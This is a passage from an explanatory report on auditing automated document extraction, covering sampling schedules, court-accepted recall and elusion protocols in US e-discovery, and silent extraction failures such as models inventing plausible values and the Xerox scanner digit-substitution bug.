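Published sampling rates are scarce. Hyperscience's *Transcription Settings* gives one schedule, though customers can have it changed. The system audits 10% of fields until it has about 5,000 audit records, then 5% up to 10,000, 3% up to 15,000, 2.5% up to 50,000 and 1% after that. The company in the running example would reach 1% after about 20 months if it kept all its records. It would then audit 10,000 fields a year, including about 135 accepted fields a week.

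A percentage is a convenient but wrong way to set the size of an audit, because what an audit can show depends on the number of fields checked. One per cent of a million fields is plenty, but one per cent of 5,000 contract fields is only 50, and finding no errors in 50 fields shows only that the error rate is below 5.8%.

The schedule also loosens as records accumulate, whatever the audits find. Manufacturing standards instead tie the amount of inspection to results. According to SQC Online, a site about sampling plans, inspectors start with normal inspection, move to larger samples for suppliers with a history of low quality, and apply easier terms to those with a history of high quality. Another rule covers when to stop accepting goods based on samples at all. A company could similarly double its weekly audit after an alarm and reduce it only after, say, a year without one.

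The US government audits Medicare payments on a much larger scale. CMS, the agency that runs the programme, draws a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims for each reporting period, and an independent contractor checks them against the medical records. Until 2002 a different office used about 6,000 claims, which was enough for a national error rate but not for rates by contractor or type of service. According to The O&P EDGE, a trade magazine, the sample was 50,000 claims before the 2025 reporting year. HHS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts improper payments at 6.55% for fiscal 2025, or $28.83 billion. These are payments that broke Medicare's rules, including claims with missing paperwork, so the rate is a poor measure of data extraction errors. The design is still a good model because the auditors are independent of those who processed the claims and the sample is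 large enough to show where the errors are.

### When to validate again

A passed audit applies only to the system the company tested. After a new model version, an edited prompt, a different OCR engine or a new cut-off, the company needs to audit a fresh sample of at least 299 documents before anyone relies on the changed system. The team can use old audit documents to check quickly whether a new version is obviously worse, but can't use them to certify it if they have already used the errors in those documents to improve the software. Walia and colleagues found errors in 30.0% of narratives with their first prompts and 6.7% after fixing the problems they had found. They acknowledge that the second figure may be too low because they used the same documents to find the problems and test the fixes. Vendors can update a model without the customer asking, so the contract should require notice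 or let the company stay on a fixed version until it has run the new audit.

New types of document need testing even when the software hasn't changed. Hyperscience sets its cut-offs separately for each form layout, and warns that after a layout changes, people will have to handle more fields until the new layout has enough audit records. The US Census Bureau took a bigger risk in 2010, when its system processed more than 56 types of form after a 2008 rehearsal that tested only a handful of them (Coon, Osborne and Muenzer, 2012, *2010 Census Decennial Response Integration System Paper Questionnaire Data Capture Assessment Report*).

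The company can check every invoice from a new supplier at first, counting whole invoices because errors cluster within them. After 29 clean invoices in a row, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of that supplier's invoices contain an error, and after 59, fewer than 5%. A supplier that sends one invoice a month would take almost five years to reach 59, so people should keep checking its invoices, or the company should group them with others that look the same.

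### Going back to full checking

An alarm is useful only if the company can act on it. Someone needs the authority to turn the checks back on without waiting for a meeting, and the old review screens must still work. The company also needs the document images, because an alarm puts every value accepted since the last good audit in doubt.

Finding enough people is the harder requirement. At 24 seconds a field, checking a million fields a year takes about 128 hours a week, the work of a little over three full-time clerks. Checking only the doubtful 30% takes 38 hours, about one clerk's work. If the other two have left, the company must find 90 hours of work a week at short notice to resume full checking, and rechecking a single week's accepted values takes another 90. If it can't find those hours, it should start with the fields where errors cost most. Checking every account number takes about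 13 hours a week.

The clerk who stays also gets out of practice with ordinary invoices after a year of seeing only doubtful fields. Rotating the weekly audit among several people in the accounts team keeps more of them able to do the work, though checking 200 fields gives only an hour or two of practice.

Reversing a plan to automate can be expensive, as it was in the 2010 census. The bureau had planned for census takers to record follow-up interviews on handheld computers, and its contractor had based its bid on needing one fewer processing centre as a result. Returning to paper added 63.5 million forms and more than $161 million to the contract. The centres coped because the contractor had designed the system to expand by duplicating tested units. Coon and colleagues judge that the change could otherwise have cost much more.

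## Validation protocols that courts have accepted in lawsuits

A company that audits its own extraction software chooses the sample, the auditors and the pass mark, but in a lawsuit an opponent can dispute all three before a judge. US lawyers have argued since at least 2012 about how to validate software that sorts documents by relevance, and some of the resulting protocols are detailed enough for a company to copy.

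### The duty to search

In a US civil suit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The party that receives a request has to search its own files and hand over the documents that answer it, which lawyers call responsive or relevant, except for privileged ones such as letters between a lawyer and a client. The requesting party can't search the files itself, so it relies on its opponent to find documents that may hurt the opponent's own case.

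Two parts of Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern how hard a party must search for documents its opponent requests. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each response, certifying that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the response complies with the rules. A judge can penalize a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the money at stake, the importance of the issues, how much the documents would help resolve them, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit.

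Neither rule sets an error rate, and neither requires a lawyer to read every document, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out about Rule 26(g). Reading them all is often too expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that price, a million documents would cost almost $2.5 million, which is more than many lawsuits are worth.

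### How judges came to accept software

In the older form of technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and people read only the documents above a cut-off. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve this method, relying on the quality checks that the parties had planned. He also wrote that courts were unlikely to be able to approve a stopping point until the lawyers had trained the software and checked its results.

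Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it "now black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let a party use TAR if it wants to. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), he left the choice of method to the party doing the search. These rulings did not settle how accurate a search has to be. Kelly Twigger, a discovery lawyer, says in a podcast episode that judges in the early rulings looked at whether the process was reasonable and cooperative, although lawyers have generally been able to defend a recall of 70% to 80% (Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*).

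### The Broiler Chicken test

The most influential way of measuring recall comes from an antitrust case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Jeffrey Gilbert, a magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered every party to run a six-step test of its review once it believed the review was complete (Gilbert, 2018). Maura Grossman, co-author of the reanalysis of the Redgrave study described earlier, also signed the order as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to manage part of a case.

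1. The party divides its documents into those that the review marked relevant, those that a person read and rejected, and those that nobody read because of the software's ranking.
2. It draws random samples of 500 marked documents, 500 rejected documents and 2,000 unread documents.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and hides which group each came from and how anyone had labelled it.
4. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 and labels each one.
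5. The party uses the lawyer's labels to estimate how many relevant documents each group contains, and calculates recall.
6. It gives the other side the label for every sampled document, and a copy of each relevant one that the review had missed, unless it is privileged.

The estimate for each group is the size of the group multiplied by the share of its sample that the lawyer called relevant. Recall is then

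relevant documents marked / (relevant documents marked + relevant documents rejected + relevant documents unread)

Suppose a party has a million documents, with the following results.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Read and rejected | 40,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 7,200 |

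Recall is 54,000 / 63,200, or about 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 16 relevant documents in the bottom row, each of which represents 450 others. Since these 16 were found in a sample of 2,000, the unread group could plausibly contain anywhere from about 4,100 to 11,700 relevant documents (a 95% confidence interval). That alone means recall could be anywhere between about 80% and 90%.

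A plain random sample of 3,000 documents from the whole million would measure recall about as precisely, since it would contain roughly 190 relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a plain sample for most cases because it is simpler. Sampling each group separately has the advantage of showing where the review lost documents. In the example, the lawyers could recover at most 2,000 documents by retraining their reviewers and at most 7,200 by reading further down the ranking.

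Under Gilbert's order, relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected count as misses. This also corrects the flaw that made the quality check in the Redgrave study misleading.

The order applies the same test to a review done entirely by people. Because reviewers have read every document, there is no unread group to sample, so the party samples 500 of the documents they marked relevant and 2,500 of those they rejected. This requirement is unusual, since Ahmadia and colleagues say that lawyers rarely validate a manual review. It also means that a party can't avoid the test by refusing to use software.

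### What 70% to 80% means

According to the order, a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% is "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review, so a review can be adequate below that range or inadequate above it. The parties also have to look at the missed documents. If the 7,200 unread documents are mostly copies of meeting invitations that the other side already has, missing them matters little. If the sample turns up an email that nobody had seen and that bears on the central dispute, the party may have to keep searching even if estimated recall is 85%. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023), a template for such agreements (ESI stands for electronically stored information), also combines a quantitative assessment with a qualitative one.

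A figure of 70% sounds low partly because the answer key is one lawyer's opinion, and even careful reviewers often disagree about relevance.

The recall figure also doesn't count relevant documents that the party removed before the review began. Gilbert assumed that the collection was adequate, and it contained only documents that survived keyword searches or other filters. If the keywords caught 80% of the relevant documents and the review found 85% of those, overall recall would be 68%. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), by contrast, magistrate judge Robert Illman ordered the parties to disclose "end-to-end recall" on request, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. That figure still depends on which set of documents a party starts counting from.

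Lawyers were still using the template on 20 July 2026, when both sides in an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several insurers submitted an agreed protocol to a Massachusetts court in a *Joint Progress Report* (2026). The protocol uses the same three groups and formula, with smaller samples of 400, 400 and 1,200 documents. In the chicken example, about ten of the 1,200 unread documents would be relevant, and the uncertainty from that sample alone would give recall a range of about 77% to 91%.

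Under the Zelis protocol, a review with an estimated recall of at least 70% is presumptively valid, though the parties must still consider what it missed. The threshold applies to the estimate, not to the lower end of its confidence interval, so a review with a true recall of exactly 70% would pass about half the time. The audits in the previous section would pass software right at the limit only 5% of the time. Lawyers can accept the looser standard because the other side can still object to a review that passes. A company that used the 70% threshold without a similar way to object would have a much weaker test.

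Another of the protocol's rules is easier to adopt. Before using the software, a party has to identify files the software can't handle, such as images, recordings and scans with too little readable text. The party must tell the other side about these files, and it must review them by hand unless it objects that a file isn't suitable for manual review either.

### An agreed protocol for generative AI

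Generative AI tools work from prompts that describe what counts as relevant, so there may be no labelled training set. Twigger believes the first agreed protocol to treat this kind of review as its own category came from *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright suit by authors against an AI company over the training of its models. Illman, the judge in *Tremblay*, approved the protocol, and the court entered it on 7 July 2026.

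*Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, from eDiscovery Today, describes a protocol for a party that uses AI to decide which documents to hand over. The party must disclose the model and its version, any filtering done beforehand, the types of document excluded from the AI's review, and every prompt. If it changes a prompt, it must send the other side a marked-up copy within three business days. People must confirm decisions about privilege and check for content the AI invented. Twigger quotes a clause under which lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy and completeness of everything they hand over.

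The protocol also requires the party to draw a random sample of the null set, the documents that the AI excluded as not relevant, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points. The parties expect the elusion rate, the share of the null set that turns out to be relevant, to be at most 3%. If it is higher, they must confer and take corrective measures. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the wording as "shall not exceed 3%".

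Twigger calls these terms demanding and says she would not have agreed to them. The federal rules don't require a party to disclose its prompts or its elusion rate. She guesses that Cerebras's lawyers, who also defend OpenAI in similar cases, had seen OpenAI lose most of its disclosure disputes and decided that an agreement would be cheaper.

The margin of error is less demanding than it sounds. The sample size for a margin *d* is

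*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the share that the party expects to find. The cautious choice of 50% gives 2,401 documents for a two-point margin. A party that expects 3% needs only 280. Two points either way is also very wide when the limit itself is 3%. If 8 of 280 sampled documents are relevant, the estimated elusion rate is 2.9%, which passes, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.5%.

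### A low elusion rate can hide poor recall

Suppose a review of a million documents correctly marks 40,000 as relevant, wrongly marks 10,000 as relevant, and puts the other 950,000 in the null set. If the elusion rate is 3%, the review meets the Cerebras limit. But it has missed 28,500 relevant documents (3% of 950,000), so its recall is 40,000 / 68,500, or 58%.

Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that were found. The two differ because the null set is usually huge and relevant documents are usually few. To reach 75% recall in this example, the elusion rate would have to be no higher than about 1.4%. The same 3% elusion rate can also occur with good recall if relevant documents are common.

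| Relevant documents found | Missed, at 3% of a null set of 950,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28,500 | 26% |
| 40,000 | 28,500 | 58% |
| 200,000 | 28,500 | 88% |

If 3% of a collection is relevant, software that marked every document as irrelevant would have an elusion rate of 3% and a recall of zero.

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, the company that sells the AI tool in the Redgrave study, warn lawyers against reading elusion as the opposite of recall. In one of their examples, 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and the party samples 1,500 from the null set and finds ten relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but recall is about 67% and could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Measuring recall to within five points takes a random sample with about 385 relevant documents, which means sampling more than 19,000 documents if only 2% are relevant.

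The Cerebras protocol requires a party to report recall and precision along with elusion, so the other side would see the 58%. But the duty to take corrective measures depends on elusion alone. In *Tremblay*, the parties argued over whether to validate by recall or by elusion, and Illman ordered disclosure of recall, which better measures what the other side is missing.

### Who gets to see the numbers

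The Cerebras disclosures came from an agreement, but a week earlier the same court had refused to order similar ones in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service. LinkedIn filtered its files with 25 search strings, then used Relativity aiR, the AI tool from the Redgrave study, to decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were relevant. People checked only samples from each category of the AI's decisions. The subscribers asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking. They also wanted the AI to read all the files of the 19 employees whose documents LinkedIn was searching.

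Magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused all of this in an order signed on 30 June 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use TAR to filter out irrelevant documents, and she treated the AI tool as a form of TAR. She wrote that courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands to know how the other side searched, unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents. They also hadn't shown that any of the search strings was too narrow, and the files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes.

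Peck, who approved TAR in 2012, now works at the law firm DLA Piper, whose *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. That reading is generous, since the firm also notes that neither the subscribers nor the court questioned the practice. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) says the issue "was not the subject of a ruling". Beeler had no accuracy figures, because she declined the subscribers' request to order their release. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and a vendor who cites it as proof that unchecked AI is reliable enough would be claiming more than the judge decided.

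ComplexDiscovery describes the difficulty this leaves for the party receiving documents. Only the party that ran the search has the null set, so only it can measure elusion. The receiving party must show a specific gap before it can see that measurement, even though the measurement is what would reveal gaps. It can still find gaps by, for example, comparing the documents it received with those from another source and looking for missing parts of email threads.

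Two days after Beeler signed her order, magistrate judge Thomas Hixson of the same court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant when they first trained the software. In that case, *FTC v. Uber*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had received about 18,000 documents, which Uber described as a quarter of the total. The FTC thought a total of 72,000 was far too low, while Uber expected about 156,000 once it had included Slack messages. They also disagreed about why Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber said the search terms were broad, and the FTC said Uber's idea of relevance was too narrow. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data".

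If the FTC found 15 relevant documents in a sample of 300 that reviewers had rejected, that would suggest that about 5% of all the documents they rejected were relevant. For every 100 documents they read, the reviewers would then be marking 10 as relevant and missing about 4.5, a recall of about 69% before counting any errors by the software. If the FTC found no relevant documents in the sample, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected documents were relevant.

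Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the deadline for handing over the documents was 11 days away. Since the ruling was about timing, it is little evidence of which figure is right.

The two rulings can be reconciled because the FTC had a specific reason for doubt and asked for documents that could confirm or remove it, while the subscribers in *Schulte* had a general suspicion and asked for statistics that their own agreement didn't cover. Berman and colleagues add that judges were already split on how much a party must reveal about its TAR process. Minerva26, Twigger's company, advises parties in *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) to write the metrics they want into the protocol at the start of the case. The advice also suits companies buying extraction software, because a vendor is unlikely to volunteer its error data after the contract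 is signed.

Courts outside the US may be more cautious about leaving the final decision to AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that in December 2025 a UK tribunal, in *Gormsen v. Meta*, neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review, but found it acceptable where it supplements human review under rigorous checks.

### Whether recall and precision test the right thing

In March 2026, before any of these orders, Peck played the judge in a mock hearing on generative AI and ruled that validation statistics made the review defensible. In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron objected that recall and precision measure retrieval, whereas a language model also interprets documents when it summarizes them, groups them by theme and gives reasons for withholding them. A high recall figure doesn't show that any of this is right. He added that the same prompt can produce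 materially different results an hour later, and quoted Grossman's complaint that lawyers had started using generative AI without the independent testing that TAR went through in a series of public trials.

The objection about interpretation is right about summaries but much weaker for relevance decisions. If the AI decides only whether to hand over a document, the other side receives the document, not the AI's reasoning. An expert who reads a blind sample can tell whether the decision was right, even if the AI reached it for a bad reason. Cameron largely accepted this in his July article on the Redgrave study, writing that statistics can validate yes-or-no classification but that a chronology or case narrative has no answer key. Ahmadia and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that lawyers should not accept them in place of sampling.

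Ahmadia and colleagues answer the objection about repeatability by arguing that current models vary only slightly between runs, and that a model set always to choose its most likely answer is more consistent than human reviewers. They have an interest in saying so, but there is a better answer that doesn't depend on their comparison. If a party runs the AI over its documents and then samples the results of that run, the sample measures the decisions the party used, even if a second run would have produced different ones. Variation does matter if the party tests a prompt on a sample first and relies on that test for the full run, as they suggest doing to save money, though they recommend testing again at the end in most cases.

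Cameron's complaint that AI is "marking its own homework" is harder to dismiss, though the problem is more with the people than the AI. Under the Broiler Chicken order, the party being tested chooses the expert, who may have worked on the original review. An expert with a narrow idea of relevance will find few missed documents, so recall will look high. The other side receives the missed documents that the expert called relevant but not the documents called irrelevant, so it can't judge whether the expert's standard was too narrow. The 300 documents in *FTC v. Uber* make that judgment possible.

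Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a step that would make the problem worse. After the blind reading, the expert rechecks every document on which the expert and the review disagreed, this time seeing the review's decision, and changes the label if warranted. Rechecking only the disagreements cannot increase their number, so the review's score can go up but not down. Some of the changes will be corrections, but people tend to defer to an answer they have been shown, and nobody rechecks the documents on which the expert and the review made the same mistake. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend logging every change, and a party that follows their method should report recall before and after the second reading.

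### What carries over to extraction

Much of the Broiler Chicken design would work for extracted values. A company can divide its fields into those the software filled in and nobody checked, those a clerk checked, and those the software left empty. It can then mix samples from all three groups and have someone find the right values on the page without knowing what the database contains. The result measures how well the software and the clerks perform together.

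The company with 10,000 contracts had software that recorded 7,940 of them as having no renewal clause and was wrong about 100. Reading all 7,940 would cost $119,100. Reading a random 1,200 would cost $18,000 and find about 15 missed clauses. From that sample, the company could estimate that its software finds about 95% of renewal clauses, with a plausible range of 92% to 97%. It would still have to decide whether to look for the remaining missed clauses, which it could estimate at roughly 85.

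Elusion is as misleading here as in a lawsuit. The 100 missed renewals are 1.3% of the contracts recorded as "none", well within the Cerebras limit. The measure is almost worthless for rarer clauses. If one contract in a hundred requires a company to deposit its source code with a third party, software that never reports such a clause has an elusion rate of only 1%. A company should therefore set limits on the recall of each important field, and deliberately collect enough contracts with the rare clauses to measure it.

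The 70% to 80% standard should not apply to business extraction. Judges can accept it because many relevant documents repeat each other, so a fact missing from one email often appears in another, but an invoice has only one account number. If the company's software found 70% of its 2,000 renewal clauses, it would miss 600, and at the earlier estimate of $4,000 for each missed renewal the loss would be $2.4 million. Proportionality does apply, but for a business it amounts to the cost rule, which can justify a far stricter limit for one field than for another.

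The Broiler Chicken test also covers only a fixed set of documents that the software has already processed, so it can't show how well the software will handle next month's invoices. It suits outputs that have a right answer, such as a renewal date, which a reader can find on the page or calculate from it. If the company also asks the software to summarize each supplier's obligations in a paragraph, Cameron's objection applies in full, and no recall figure will show whether the summary is faithful.

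The largest difference is that a lawsuit has an opponent with a reason to look for omissions. The FTC noticed that a total seemed too small, argued about it and persuaded a judge to order a sample. Nobody checks a company's contract database this way. A supplier will complain if the software reads its invoice total too low and it is underpaid, but it may not complain if it is overpaid. The other party to a contract has no reason to point out an approaching cancellation deadline.

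A company could assign an internal auditor from outside the team that runs the software to oversee the validation. The auditor would choose the sample, include the empty fields, and review the documents the experts marked correct as well as those they marked wrong. The auditor would also need the authority to demand more data on suspicion alone, an authority the subscribers in *Schulte* did not have. The manager who wants to drop the human check could sign a statement of what the team tested and found, much as a lawyer signs discovery responses under Rule 26(g).

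## Silent failure on unusual documents

A silent failure is a wrong or missing value in output that looks normal, so nothing prompts a check. An audit measures how well software handles the documents a company usually receives, and a guarantee on accepted fields covers only documents like those in the calibration set. The software can therefore fail on unusual documents without affecting the audit results or the guarantee.

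When extraction fails visibly, a clerk checks the document. The program may crash, leave a required field blank, report a confidence score below the cut-off or extract amounts that don't add up. The check takes time, but these failures seldom put false data into the accounts.

Random errors can be silent too, since a misread digit may have a confidence score of 0.99. But they are scattered over many suppliers and fields, so a sample gives a good estimate of how many there are. On an unusual kind of document, the software may get the same field wrong every time, while the total number of errors hardly changes.

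### How unusual documents go wrong

In March 2026 a user of Automation Anywhere's document software described one such error in a forum post, *Document Automation Extraction consistently getting wrong text values* (2026). The software always extracted the purchase order number on a supplier's invoice, 20493307, as 00439307. The wrong number had the right length, and the text around it was correct. Changing the OCR engine made no apparent difference.

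A new layout can have the same effect. If a supplier moves the pre-discount amount to where the total used to be, the software may record it as the total on every invoice from then on. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 5,000 annual reports in which AI made most of its errors on figures that the companies had disclosed. It took the wrong figure, misread the scale or confused one line with another.

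Poor scans cause both misread and invented values. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested extraction from scanned psychological assessments. On one questionnaire, 119 of 497 errors came from rotated, blurred or speckled scans, and accuracy was systematically lower on pages scanned upside down. On the cognitive tests, 36 of 260 errors were numbers that did not appear on the page. A clerk would notice an upside-down page, but only if the software sent it for review. In the receipts that *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) examined, OCR errors often changed a date or an amount but left it in the right field, so the database received a wrong value that looked normal.

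When models read handwriting, the usual error is one misread digit. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest commercial model that Munim and colleagues tried on the Bangladeshi land registers, got 49 of 200 record numbers wrong, and in 37 of those it misread one digit. A record number with one wrong digit is still plausible, and a similar mistake in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record.

A document's language affects both how well a model reads it and how well the model's confidence score identifies errors. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) found that some models drifted into unrelated English when the page was in a script with little training data. A model might therefore turn a Georgian invoice into a fluent English description of goods that aren't on it. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) asked five models how likely their own answers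 were to be true. For four of them, this score separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Chinese than in English, and some of those four were about equally accurate in both languages. The combined results for all five models hid the decline.

An extracted value can match the original contract exactly and still be wrong because an amendment changed it, as with the renewal deadline that was two years too early. The print is clear, the confidence score is high, and any second model that sees only the original contract would give the same answer.

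### Plausible values for unreadable text

Older OCR programs usually fail by misreading characters. A vision-language model can also write text that fits the context but that the page doesn't support.

Cheques are a good test because they state the amount twice, in figures and in words, and a mismatch can be a sign of fraud. In *CARLAR Influence*, a paper from the bank BNY, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) selected 243 cheques on which the two recorded amounts differed or one was blank. On the unaltered images, GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 5.3% of the cheques and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 5.8%. The researchers then covered the figures with a black box and asked for the amount in figures, taking the amount in words from the full image. Matches rose to 73.7% for GPT-4.1 and 49.0% for Claude. When they covered the words instead, the rates barely changed, at 6.2% and 5.8%.

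As the researchers point out, a match does not prove that the model copied one amount from the other. Few real cheques have a black box on them, and the models date from 2025. But the result is a reason to be wary of checks that compare one field with another. If a stain hides an invoice total and the model calculates it from the net amount and the tax, the figures will add up even if the printed total was different.

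Confidence scores did not reliably expose the problem. In a separate run, GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged about 95 out of 100 on the cheques where it returned matching amounts, compared with 84 for the figures and 75 for the words across all cheques. Claude's confidence in the figures was lower on the cheques where it returned matching amounts than on the rest.

To reduce false matches, the researchers also tried showing the model a picture of ten worked examples before each cheque. Claude's false matches fell from 7.0% to 0.4%, but GPT-4.1's rose from 2.9% to 9.5%. The share of cheques on which GPT-4.1 got both amounts right also rose, from 64.6% to 73.7%, so a company using GPT-4.1 that tracked only accuracy would have adopted the change and received more false matches.

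Telling a model not to guess may not work either. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested freely available systems on 175 microfilmed pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship. They told the models not to invent text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models whose output they show wrote plausible words anyway. Some also added names to lists that were clearly legible, which is alarming in an archive investigators use to establish what happened to victims. The paper gives examples of these inventions but doesn't count them.

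Its error rates do show how unevenly errors are spread across pages. The best model got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, but the mean was 11.17%. If nine pages in ten had the median rate, the tenth would need an error rate of about 96% to produce that mean. A company that tried the model on a handful of pages could easily see only pages with few errors.

Models sometimes change text that they can read. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an Amazon study, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 clearly printed pages, so that "problem" might become "prbolem". Restoring the normal spelling accounted for 59% of the errors that olmOCR-2, a specialized model, made on the scrambled English words. The share was 27% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, and zero for two traditional OCR programs.

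Changing unexpected words to more likely ones would help with a typing mistake but could turn an unusual surname into a common one. Not every model does this. Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the altered words and handled the altered pages about as well as traditional OCR. The test covered only words, so it doesn't show how often models "correct" an odd-looking amount.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test closer to office work, using blurred, covered or faded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. They labelled which parts of each image were reliable so the test could detect guessing. Lonkar argues that live systems should also distinguish reading from guessing. The software should be able to mark a field as absent, illegible or inferred, and a value inferred from context should not count as a successful reading.

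### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

If a model's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did, unusual documents would go to people automatically. In August, *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) introduced ConfBench, a benchmark that tests whether this happens on damaged pages. The paper applied 20 kinds of artificial degradation, such as stains, folds, shadows and poor photocopying, to a set of documents. This produced 1,346 variants and more than 70,000 evaluations of individual fields. The paper tested four commercial and three open models.

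Calibration varied by model, from nearly perfect, with confidence falling as accuracy fell, to severely overconfident, with confidence staying much too high. Within the Claude family, more capable models were better calibrated. Across families, model size was a poor guide to calibration. Giving a model the OCR text along with the image also made its confidence scores more accurate.

As in the earlier studies, adjusting the confidence scores afterwards corrected their overall level but not their ranking. A company would need labelled examples of damaged pages to correct an overconfident model's cut-off this way.

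ConfBench covers a narrower range of documents than its size suggests. According to the dataset's description, *FCC Invoices Verified Augmented*, all the variants come from 75 invoices for broadcast advertising. The description lists 18 kinds of degradation, which fits the number of variants better than 20 does, since 75 × 18 is 1,350. The degradations used settings described as safe for OCR, so many pages probably stayed legible. They also changed only the image, so the benchmark can't show how confidence changes when a company receives a new type of document, an unfamiliar language or an amendment.

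ConfBench's findings also conflict with the land-register study on which signal to use. In ConfBench, the probability of a value's first token was a better guide than the average probability of all its tokens. A company has to find out which signal works on its own documents, including the unusual ones.

### The Xerox copiers

The best-known silent failure in document processing came from Xerox scanners, not a language model. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how he and others scanned a construction plan in July 2013 and printed the scan. The copy listed one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, a figure of 21.11 had become 14.13. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed because the costs should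 have been in ascending order.

The copiers saved space by cutting the page image into small patches and, when two patches looked alike, storing one and using it in both places. If a copier matched a 6 with an 8, it put a sharp 8 where the 6 had been. Character recognition was switched off, so the error was in the image itself.

Xerox's support staff did not know that the machines could make these substitutions, although the manual mentioned it. The company first told customers that the factory settings were safe. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at those settings, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that affected every compression mode. In a question-and-answer sheet, Xerox (2013) promised a patch that would end the substitutions in all modes, and the first patches came out on 22 August. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch, but Xerox had no central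 list of customers, so Kriesel could not tell how many ever received it. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the image format involved, JBIG2, from archival use.

A person comparing the database with the scans would not have caught these errors, because the two would have matched. An audit based on the scans, or a second model reading them, would have missed the errors for the same reason. People noticed the errors because the numbers conflicted with something else on the page, but only the original paper could show the correct numbers. A company that destroys its paper after scanning can no longer make that check.

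Documented cases involving AI are scarcer, partly because unnoticed failures go unreported. Fortune (2025) described one in the UK's National Health Service, where an AI tool from Anima Health produced a false medical record. The patient had tonsillitis, but the record listed likely angina due to coronary artery disease. The patient was then invited to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false record. The tool was summarizing rather than extracting fields, but the harm arose the same way, when a later process relied on a plausible entry. An NHS worker told Fortune that many elderly or less literate patients might not know anything was wrong.

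### Why a random audit misses one supplier

Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, 0.5% of them (500) from one supplier, and the software always records the amount before discount as the total on that supplier's invoices. The company overpays by $40 each time, or $20,000 a year, and the supplier has little reason to complain.

A random audit of 200 invoices has a 37% chance (0.995^200) of including none from this supplier. It has another 37% chance of including exactly one, and a single wrong total looks like an ordinary slip. Only 26% of such audits would include two or more, enough to suggest a pattern.

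Monitoring the overall error rate would not catch this problem either. With ten fields on each invoice, the 500 wrong totals are 0.05% of the million fields extracted in a year. If 1% of fields were already wrong, the rate would rise to about 1.05%. That increase would rarely trigger the weekly alarm described earlier, which goes off at six errors in 200 fields.

Larger samples help, but they can still miss the smallest suppliers. An audit of 598 invoices has a 95% chance of including at least one from the supplier in the example. If a supplier sends one invoice a month, an audit of 10,000 invoices, a tenth of the year's volume, has a 28% chance of including none of them.

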